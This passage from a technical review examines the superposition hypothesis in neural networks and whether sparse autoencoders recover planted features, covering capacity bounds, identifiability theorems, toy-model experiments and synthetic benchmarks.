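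But the contrast is less one-sided than it sounds. Researchers can sometimes manipulate scenes directly. Bansal and colleagues, for example, could switch shadows and textures on and off in their rendered rooms. The objects in a scene are also already there to be counted, whereas looking inside a network reveals only more numbers.

Overlap between feature directions does not by itself prove interference, even when every weight is known. If one linear layer computes $h = Wf$ and the next applies a matrix $U$ to $h$, then replacing $W$ with $MW$ and $U$ with $UM^{-1}$, for any invertible $M$, leaves the output exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings. For example, two features may have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $M$ leaves the first unchanged and sends the second to (0.5, 1), the directions overlap, but the adjusted next layer still reads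 both features without error. No choice of $M$ can change whether features outnumber dimensions, but counting the features requires first deciding what a feature is.

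## What mathematics shows about compressing and recovering sparse causes

We can assume a list of features and work out mathematically what a narrow layer could do with them, leaving the problem of what counts as a feature for later. The superposition hypothesis and the use of dictionaries to test it depend on two things. A layer must be able to hold more features than it has dimensions in a form that later layers can use, and it must be possible to recover the dictionary's atoms from the data alone. Sparse coding of images depends only on the second, because it can work with a complete dictionary, which has as many atoms as the data has dimensions.

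### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition is the pair of on-off features on a single axis, mentioned earlier, that Shi and colleagues analyse. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the layer stores the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU readout takes $\max(h, 0)$ as its estimate of $f_1$ and $\max(-h, 0)$ as its estimate of $f_2$. The best linear readout of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. With $p = 0.1$ there are four cases:

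| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | ReLU estimate of $f_1$ | Linear estimate of $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are on, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The variance of $f_1$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the readout explains $1 - 0.01/0.09$, or 89%, of it. In general, the readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is 99% at $p = 0.01$ and 0% at $p = 0.5$.

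The linear readout has a mean squared error of 0.045, half the variance of a feature. Making the features rarer does not reduce this fraction, because half of the variance of $h$ always comes from the other feature. The linear readout errs whenever either feature is on, while the ReLU readout errs only when both are on.

The layer could instead store $f_1$ alone and have the decoder always output the average value, 0.1, for $f_2$. The total squared error would then be 0.09, compared with 0.02 for storing both features and using the ReLU. Sharing the dimension gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one third.

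The example works only because the features cannot be negative. If $f_1$ could equal −1, it would produce the same $h$ as $f_2 = 1$, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart. Coefficients in the image model take both signs, so a single dimension could not hold two of them in this way. The example also depends on how often the features coincide, since two rare features that always appear together would give $h = 0$ on every input.

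### How many directions fit in a layer

A layer of width $m$ can hold far more than $m$ directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The probability that two random directions have an inner product larger than $t$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-mt^2/2}$. A million random directions in a layer of width 4,096 form about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, and the expected number of pairs with an inner product above $t = 0.125$ in absolute value is at most about 0.013. The chance that every pair lies within about 7 degrees of perpendicular is therefore at least about 99%. For a fixed $t$, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width.

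There is also a limit in the other direction. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues use in their account of interference, implies that for $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions some pair must have an inner product of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016. No arrangement can remove the interference entirely.

Features can be unreadable even when every pair is nearly perpendicular, because interference from several active features can add up. Suppose ten features are active, each with value 1. If their overlaps with another feature are typical in size (about 0.016) and random in sign, the combined interference is around 0.05, which is harmless. If all ten overlaps are 0.125 and have the same sign, the interference is 1.25, larger than the signal from an active feature. The width a layer needs therefore depends on whether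 the readout must work for typical combinations of active features or for every combination.

### Reading several features at once

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing from the 2000s, gives the most favourable answer. If at most $k$ of the $d$ features are active and we know all their directions, we can estimate the feature values $f$ by finding the list $f'$ that satisfies $Wf' = h$ and has the smallest sum $\sum_i |f'_i|$. This recovers every such $f$ exactly if $W$ has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector.

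The relevant vectors have up to $2k$ nonzero entries. If two different $k$-sparse lists gave the same $h$, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $W$ would map it to zero. Suitable random matrices have the property with high probability at a width of order

$$m \sim k \log(d/k) .$$

For ten active features out of a million, $k \ln(d/k)$ is about 115. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 115 gives only the scale. Counting possibilities makes the logarithm easier to understand. There are about $3 \times 10^{53}$ ways to choose ten features out of a million, so naming one choice takes about 178 bits.

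*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the sparsity limit matters, using the same three directions as the earlier three-feature example to stand for red, green and blue. A dark red made of only one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If every colour may use at most two of the three primaries, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they use all three.

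Minimising a sum over a million values takes many steps of computation, whereas the next layer of a network starts with a single linear map. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out the width needed under this restriction. For one fixed linear readout to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, for every combination of $k$ active features, a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but doubling the number active at once now requires nearly four times the width instead of about twice.

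The proof that a width of $k^2 \log d$ is enough is short. If every overlap between feature directions is at most $t/k$, then $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1 cause a total interference of at most $t$. Random directions have overlaps this small at that width. The lower limit is harder to prove because the readout directions may differ from the feature directions.

A less demanding guarantee costs less. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one combination of $k$ active features, draws the directions at random, and asks only for a high probability of success. Without noise, all the readouts are within $t$ of the true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

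$$m \geq \frac{2k}{t^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta} .$$

The next table applies these results to a million features, with $t = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With an error below 0.5, we can distinguish a feature with value 1 from an inactive one. The last column comes from the argument about overlaps of at most $t/k$.

| Active features | $k \ln(d/k)$, constant left out | Width for a linear readout of one given combination | Width for a linear readout of every combination |
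|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,530 | 25,800 |
| 50 | 495 | 7,650 | 645,000 |

The proofs show that these widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. The large difference between the last two columns comes from rare combinations whose interference all points the same way.

Vompa's formula seems more relevant to a network that processes ordinary text, because such a network mostly needs to recover typical combinations of features. But the formula assumes that the features' directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. Their interference helps when they appear together, but makes "Christmas in July" harder to recover.

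Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same contrast for on-off features and a ReLU readout with an added offset. When the active set is random, the readout can identify on the order of $m/\log d$ active features. When it must work for every active set, the limit is on the order of $\sqrt{m}$, even for the best-spread directions they study. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, again ignoring constants, these are about 300 and 64 active features.

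In the two-feature example, a ReLU raised the explained variance from 50% to 89%, while *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds that adding an offset and a nonlinearity to a linear readout barely increases capacity. These results do not conflict, because the theorem requires the readout to succeed on every combination of features, including the one in which both are on. The ReLU readout also fails on this combination, but it occurs on only 1% of inputs.

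Vompa raises the possibility that a language model uses several layers to carry out something like the compressed-sensing procedure. The model could then pack features more densely than a sparse autoencoder can recover, since the autoencoder's encoder makes only one pass. So far this is an argument about what transformers could do.

There is a strong mathematical case that millions of sparse features can share a few thousand dimensions and remain readable. But this is a fact about high-dimensional space, and it would hold even if every trained network stored fewer features than it has dimensions.

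### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute its features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a simple task in which the inputs are on-off features and each output is the AND of two of them, such as "mentions a bank" and "mentions a river". The outputs must again share dimensions.

Their lower limit comes from counting. One architecture must be able to produce the same $d'$ outputs in any of $d'!$ orders, depending on its weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. A single square layer with 8 bits per weight would then need about 1,520 neurons for a million outputs and about 2.2 million neurons for a trillion. Merely storing the outputs, with at most two active at a time and a linear readout that works for every pair, takes about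 1,030 dimensions for a million and about 1,920 for a trillion, by the same formula as in the table above.

Adler and Shavit show that a network with $n$ neurons can in general compute at most order $n^2/\log n$ such outputs, while $n$ dimensions can store exponentially many features. This limit is nearly tight, because they construct networks that compute $d'$ outputs with order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons when few inputs are active.

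The limit assumes a fixed number of layers and bits per weight. It also assumes that the architecture must be able to perform any task in the family, not just one fixed in advance. Shi and colleagues point to a construction that uses fewer neurons than the limit would suggest because it has only one task, computing all pairwise ANDs of a set of features.

The exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a network uses, because most features have to come from earlier computation. This does not rule out superposition, since $n^2/\log_2 n$ is still about 1.4 million for 4,096 neurons.

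### When the data determine a complete dictionary

All of these readouts require known feature directions. Elhage and colleagues observe that if the directions are known, compressed sensing could unfold a layer's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. The difficulty is finding the directions from the activations alone.

The atoms of a complete dictionary can be recovered if the coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian, because a mixture of independent variables looks more Gaussian than its parts. For example, with two independent Laplace coefficients, rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction makes the two atoms perpendicular. The kurtosis of the rescaled data is 6 along either atom and 4.5 halfway between them, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3. An observer can therefore find the atoms by looking for the directions in which the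 data are least Gaussian.

Heavy-tailed coefficients do not guarantee that the atoms can be identified if the coefficients are dependent. Suppose two coefficients are Gaussian, but each data point multiplies both by a common factor, which is 1 for half of the points and 3 for the rest. The data are then heavy-tailed, with a kurtosis of 4.92 in every direction. Rotating the atoms leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the original atoms cannot be identified from the data. This is a concern for photographs because patches differ in overall contrast, and a change in contrast scales all the coefficients of a patch together.

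### When the data determine an overcomplete dictionary

Exact sparsity can take the place of independence. Suppose there are five atoms in four dimensions, any four of them are linearly independent, and each data point uses exactly two. Each point then lies in the plane spanned by its two atoms, and there are ten such planes, one for each pair. The planes for {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet along the line of atom 1, while those for {1, 2} and {3, 4} meet only at the origin. With enough points in each plane, an observer can find all ten planes, and the atoms lie along the five lines where four planes meet.

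In 2015 Hillar and Sommer proved a general uniqueness theorem of this kind, and in 2019 Garfinkle and Hillar showed that small amounts of noise cause only small errors in the recovered atoms. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) strengthen the uniqueness result by allowing rival dictionaries of other sizes. Under their premises, no other well-conditioned dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active atoms per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

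They illustrate the drawback of a smaller dictionary with someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person would need another word for the absence of a sidewalk.

The theorem has three main premises:

- Every activation vector is exactly a nonnegative combination of at most $k$ atoms, with no remainder.
- No combination of $2k$ atoms comes close to cancelling out.
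- Every combination of $k$ features occurs among the possible inputs, with widely varying values.

The last premise fails for many features that people find natural. A text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so the combination of "dog" without "animal" never occurs.

Another theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately. If a learned dictionary of $n$ atoms reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every true atom that is active more often, by a constant factor, than all atoms beyond the $n$ most frequent ones combined. The theorem requires that, for every two features, some inputs contain one without the other, although a variant allows parent and child features such as "animal" and "dog".

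If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers only about 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, again up to a constant.

Peng and colleagues tested the consequences of this theory, but not its premises, on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. If true atoms exist, a small dictionary should share many atoms with every larger one. They compared an SAE of 4,096 atoms with five larger ones of up to 131,072 atoms, counting two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the atoms in the small dictionary had a match in every larger one. Two SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance.

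This is some evidence for stable structure in the activations. But 70% of 4,096 is nearly 2,900 atoms, far more than a guarantee on the order of 64 atoms can explain. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than their theorem guarantees, so the bound may be loose. Something other than true atoms, such as clusters of similar texts, could also make the dictionaries agree.

### What training a sparse autoencoder can recover

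An SAE may not find the atoms even if the data determine them. *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an early positive result. It assumes that the dictionary's atoms overlap little and that the coefficients are nonnegative and bounded away from zero when active. If the weights of a ReLU autoencoder are already close to the true atoms, its hidden layer identifies the active set with high probability, and the average gradient of the squared loss nearly vanishes. The true dictionary is therefore close to a critical point of the loss, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets there from a random start.

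*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for a simplified SAE without offsets or a sparsity penalty. When the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the best encoder uses the true directions, but the values it returns can still be wrong. In one example, the second and third features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0) because 1.0 and 0.8 nearly cancel. The first feature therefore appears to be the strongest, although it is the weakest.

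Full recovery holds only in the limit where each feature is almost always zero. Because the proof uses a fixed number of features, a layer in this limit almost never has two features active at once. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are far from this limit, with up to 300 active atoms per token on average.

Cui and colleagues also assume that all features have the same distribution, are independent, and have directions whose pairwise inner products are never positive. At most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can meet this last condition, so for a layer of width 4,096 the theorem covers at most 8,192 features and cannot apply if the layer has millions.

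In practice the number of features is also unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its own sparsity conditions, a minimal set of features can be identified from the data without knowing this number. Each data point must contain only a limited number of features, and there must be at least as many data points as features.

### Finding features from what a network does

A different route does without sparsity. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function of the form

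$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i(v_i \cdot x),$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is an unknown response to one direction $v_i$. Someone may choose any input $x$ and observe $F(x)$ with a small error. Liu gives an algorithm that finds every direction with a nonlinear response, up to sign, in a number of queries that grows only polynomially, even when there are more directions than dimensions. No two directions may be nearly identical, and no response may change arbitrarily fast.

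The nonlinearity is essential because if two responses are linear, then $2\,v_1 \cdot x + 3\,v_2 \cdot x = (2v_1 + 3v_2) \cdot x$, and only the combined direction affects the output.

Researchers can make such queries on a network with open weights. The harder premise to meet is that the rest of the network behaves almost exactly like a sum of responses to single directions. A single hidden layer has this form, but its directions are the input weights of its neurons, which anyone with the model can already read. Researchers would learn something new from the theorem only if a computation over many layers happened to have the same form. The directions it recovers are also the ones later layers respond to, and these may differ from the directions along which earlier layers write their features.

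Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, try to derive the linear sum rather than assume it. They assume that hidden variables, such as which objects are present, generate each image, and that a network trained to classify images reaches the best possible solution. If the map from hidden variables through the image to activations is invertible, and every variable matters for the task, identifiability theory implies that this map is linear. Compressed sensing could then recover the variables if they are sparse. The two steps are compatible only if the map has to be invertible just on sparse combinations of variables, because no linear map into fewer dimensions is invertible on all inputs.

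### Which premises researchers have checked

Klindt and colleagues tested additivity on a small scale. They compared a vision transformer's activations for an image of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its activations for separate images of each. Across ten such examples, the sums resembled the activations for the combined images significantly more closely than a baseline did. Raw pixels showed no such effect ($p \approx 0.88$), since adding two pictures gives a blurry mixture. The result supports additivity better for activations than for images. But they measured resemblance by the cosine, which ignores length, so the test cannot distinguish a sum from an average. It also provides no evidence about sparsity or the number of features.

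The condition on the dictionary is harder to check. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "poorly understood" whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique sparse codes. Confirming restricted isometry directly for ten active features out of a million would mean checking all of the roughly $4 \times 10^{101}$ sets of twenty atoms.

The largest overlap $\mu$ between any two atoms is easy to compute, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. Sparse codes are guaranteed to be unique if $k < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$. For the million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, with overlaps up to 0.125, this guarantees uniqueness for at most four active features. If a single pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.7, the limit falls to one. Even a favourable result would apply only to the learned atoms, which may differ from the directions the network uses.

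For images, an overcomplete dictionary is likely to contain edges that are slightly shifted copies of one another, and these overlap strongly. A more basic problem is that the recovery theorems assume each patch is a weighted sum of a few fixed atoms with little or no remainder. Occlusion violates this assumption, so the model is at best approximate for photographs. For activations, the model could be exactly right, but the evidence for its premises so far comes mainly from small tests of additivity and of predictions that other structures might also satisfy.

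## Experiments in which the causes were planted

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know every atom and coefficient and can check a method's results against them. For images, such experiments test whether dictionary learning finds sparse causes when they exist. For networks, they can also test whether training packs sparse features into a narrow layer, because the network is real even if its inputs are artificial. These experiments cannot show that photographs or texts have sparse causes, because the researchers put the causes into the data.

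### Artificial images

Olshausen and Field tried their algorithm on three artificial datasets as well as on photographs. The first consisted of sparse pixels, each with an independent value drawn from a Laplace distribution. The second replaced the pixels with gratings, which are striped patterns that cover the whole patch. The third used Gabor functions, which are short striped patterns that fade out towards their edges. The Gabor functions overlap, so these planted atoms were not perpendicular. The algorithm started from random atoms and recovered the planted ones in all three cases.

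Recovering sparse pixels is a harder test than it looks, because independent pixels with equal variance stay uncorrelated under any rotation of the axes, so only their heavy tails identify the true atoms. The penalty didn't have to match the planted distribution. Olshausen and Field used $-e^{-a^2}$ in the runs they show, instead of the $|a|$ that fits Laplace values, and their other penalties gave the same results.

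All three datasets follow the linear sum exactly, and none contains an opaque object that hides another. The tests therefore show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Because all three datasets had sparse causes, we can't tell from these tests what the algorithm returns when there are none.

### Relearning a code after compression

The closest counterpart to superposition in the image literature comes from neuroscience. Two brain regions often communicate through far fewer fibres than either has neurons. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) explored the idea that each cortical area converts its compressed input into a sparse code, processes that code, and sends on a compressed version. *Deciphering subsampled data* (Isely, Hillar and Sommer, 2010) tested whether a receiving area could learn such a code without information about how the sending area had compressed its signals.

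They built patches of 16 by 16 pixels by adding up eight atoms from a known dictionary $\Psi$, each with coefficient 1. A random matrix $\Phi$ then reduced the 256 pixels to 128 numbers. The learning algorithm received only these numbers,

$$y = \Phi x = (\Phi\Psi)\,a ,$$

and had to find a sparse dictionary for them. This is the network equation $h = Wf$ with $W = \Phi\Psi$. With 256 planted atoms, the columns of $W$ are 256 directions in 128 dimensions, so they must overlap.

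Isely and colleagues planted single pixels, the cosine patterns used in JPEG compression, and Gabor-like atoms from an earlier sparse coding run. After training, they compared the codes with uncompressed patches to see what each learned atom represented. The learned atoms closely matched the planted ones in all three cases, and the squared error of the restored patches was at most about 0.04% of the squared signal. For the cosine patterns, 95.4% of the codes used exactly the eight atoms that had generated the patch. Removing very small coefficients raised this to 100%.

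For eight active atoms out of 256, the compressed-sensing formula $k\ln(d/k)$ puts the number of dimensions needed at about 28, far below the 128 available. On noiseless patches, a decoder given the dictionary was far more accurate than one that was not, with errors limited only by the computer's precision. With noise added, the two were almost equally accurate over a wide range of noise levels, but the decoder given the dictionary did better again when the noise was very strong.

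Isely and colleagues also used real photographs to simulate three regions in a row, with the caveat that natural images have no true sparse dictionary. Each region learned a sparse code and passed a compressed version of it to the next, and Gabor-like atoms persisted through all three stages. Unlike the tests with planted atoms, this simulation compressed a sparse code instead of an image at the later stages.

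Dictionary learning can recover sparse causes from a space with fewer dimensions than causes. But Isely and colleagues used a random, untrained compression, whereas the superposition hypothesis also requires training to produce such a compression without anyone specifying it.

### Small networks with planted features

Elhage and colleagues tested that claim in their toy models. Since they had no ground truth for features, they invented some. Each input is a list of $d$ feature values. A value is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a nonzero value is a random number between 0 and 1. The network reduces the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

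$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the average of

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{d} I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ is a weight that says how much an error in feature $i$ matters.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used a network with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU stored the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but it began to store additional features along overlapping directions as the features became sparser. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the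 same way.

Two features in one dimension show how sparsity and importance combine. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance $I \leq 1$. If the network stores them in opposite directions with no offsets, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. If it stores the first feature and always outputs the average of the second, the loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is better when

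$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I} .$$

For equally important features, this means $p$ below 0.57. The threshold falls to 0.16 if the second feature is a tenth as important, and to about 0.02 if it is a hundredth as important, because an unimportant feature is worth storing only if it rarely interferes with the important one. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found an abrupt switch between the two strategies, as the theory predicts.

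### The geometry of shared dimensions

With many equally important features, the trained networks formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has $D_i = 1$, and each member of an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/2$. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the sum is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25$, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension, and the three add up to the plane's two dimensions.

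In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values of $D_i$ clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. This happens because, when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference without adding to the loss, so the directions spread out like charges that repel one another on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this neat pattern is partly specific to their small model.

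How the networks arrange features depends on which features occur together. When certain features tend to be active together, the networks usually give them perpendicular directions. With less room, the directions move close together, and with too little room for both features, the network stores only their combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Features that never occur together tend to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Many properties go together in the data that real networks learn from, so a real network short of room may store a blend of two properties that a person would list separately.

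Elhage and colleagues also placed a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that individual neurons had a meaning. With 10 features and five neurons, many neurons each responded to a single feature when the features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. Some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. These small networks were hard to train, so they trained 1,000 for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss, although typical solutions were often similar.

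Interference also made these networks more vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. As superposition formed, such changes became more than three times as damaging, and the damage closely followed the number of features per dimension. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to such changes too, but there are other good explanations for this, so the vulnerability alone is weak evidence of superposition.

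The toy models give direct evidence that gradient descent can produce superposition, and that sparsity makes it do so. But Elhage and colleagues set the sparsity, the number of features and their independence by hand. They also trained the network to reconstruct every feature. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and no term in that loss rewards keeping a feature that doesn't help with prediction. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

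### Computing with shared neurons

The bounds in the previous section suggest that storing features is easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues report that small networks can compute the absolute values of many sparse inputs in superposition. A later example that looked simpler led to a dispute.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, which lie between −1 and 1 when active. One neuron can do this for one input, so the obvious solution computes the ReLU exactly for 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The average squared value of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for an active input is 1/6, so this solution has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were jointly computing the ReLUs. Braun and colleagues already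 had doubts about this because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The inputs entered a space of 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions, and a direct path carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have inner products of around 0.03, so a little of every input leaked into every other output. Training the neurons in this setting is equivalent to training them on the target

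$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting the leakage, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

Setting $M$ to zero removed the advantage on sparse inputs. The advantage grew with the size of $M$ up to a point, and a random matrix worked about as well as the original. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network without the leakage it had been trained with, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of $M$, which 50 neurons can handle without sharing. A hand-built network based only on $M$ reproduced the pattern of losses but not the full advantage, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

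Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the direct path and changed the loss. Their network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. On this second measure, the obvious solution's loss was about 28 times the network's. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work.

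The exponent can change which solution has the lower error. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, so squared error favours computing only one function well. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all of them led to sharing.

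Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately invert this code. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size, the other feature's output was always the strongest. Given the sets, a description with only three numbers has 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Sets designed by hand do about as well.

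The sharing therefore depends on more than sparsity. The inputs were equally sparse under both losses, with two of 100 active on average, but only one loss produced sharing. Elhage and colleagues found superposition with squared error, but their networks had a ReLU after the readout, which could remove small interference. The 50-neuron network has no ReLU there, which may be why squared error favours dropping half of the functions. Language models use neither of these losses, so we can't tell from these experiments which of the two behaviours to expect from them.

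The task may matter too. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes one-layer networks that learn the ANDs of many pairs of inputs. As the number of neurons grows, these networks spread each AND over as many neurons as possible, which reduces the error. A network can therefore spread a computation over many neurons for reasons other than a shortage of neurons.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

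In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the features when they inspected the network, whereas an SAE has to find them from activations alone. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 of them active in each data point. They gave the SAEs the correct number of atoms and the correct average number of active atoms, which nobody could do for a language model.

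They compared four types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each data point, here 20, while BatchTopK keeps that number only on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first atoms must reconstruct the data as well as they can by themselves.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted directions. BatchTopK found three, counting a direction as found if its cosine with some atom exceeded 0.8. TopK found 99.9%, so the directions were possible to find. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active atoms allows fewer alternative solutions.

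The task was very crowded. With 20 of 3,200 features active, $k\ln(d/k)$ is about 101, which is as large as the width even without the missing constant. In a simple readout, interference is typically almost 0.5 and the signal is about 1, so on an average data point roughly 50 inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one. We don't know whether real layers are this crowded, so the low recovery rates may be too pessimistic a forecast for language models.

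In a second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9% each. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This agrees with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for atoms that are frequent enough.

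*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Here $k\ln(d/k)$ is about 210, so the test is much less crowded. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a general one, such as "dog", is active too. Others tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real dictionaries to have fewer atoms than there are true features.

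They treated each atom as a detector for the feature it matched best, and scored it by combining the share of the feature's occurrences it detected with the share of its activations that were correct. The best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, scored about 0.88 out of a possible 1. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So at least for these features, the information was available to a linear readout, and the SAEs missed some of it.

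Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark and measured the average cosine between true and learned directions. The table shows these results, for 20 active atoms, next to those from their own data.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Average cosine on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
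| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 |

Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best at recovering features. The two groups used different measures and training settings, so a ranking of SAE types from one synthetic test may not hold in another.

A more thorough search for the right coefficients did not help recover the features either. Matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, it gave the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its atoms matched the true features less closely. A flexible search can evidently fit the data with the wrong atoms by using accidental overlaps between directions.

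Hierarchies cause a further problem, called feature absorption. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have the value 1. The true code has a total activity of 2. An atom that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector with a single coefficient of 1.41, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The "dog" atom is then inactive whenever the dog is a golden retriever. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), which tests SAEs on planted nested features, notes that theory predicts this merging at the minimum of the loss, which trained SAEs do not always reach. The outcome can therefore depend on the training as well as on the loss.

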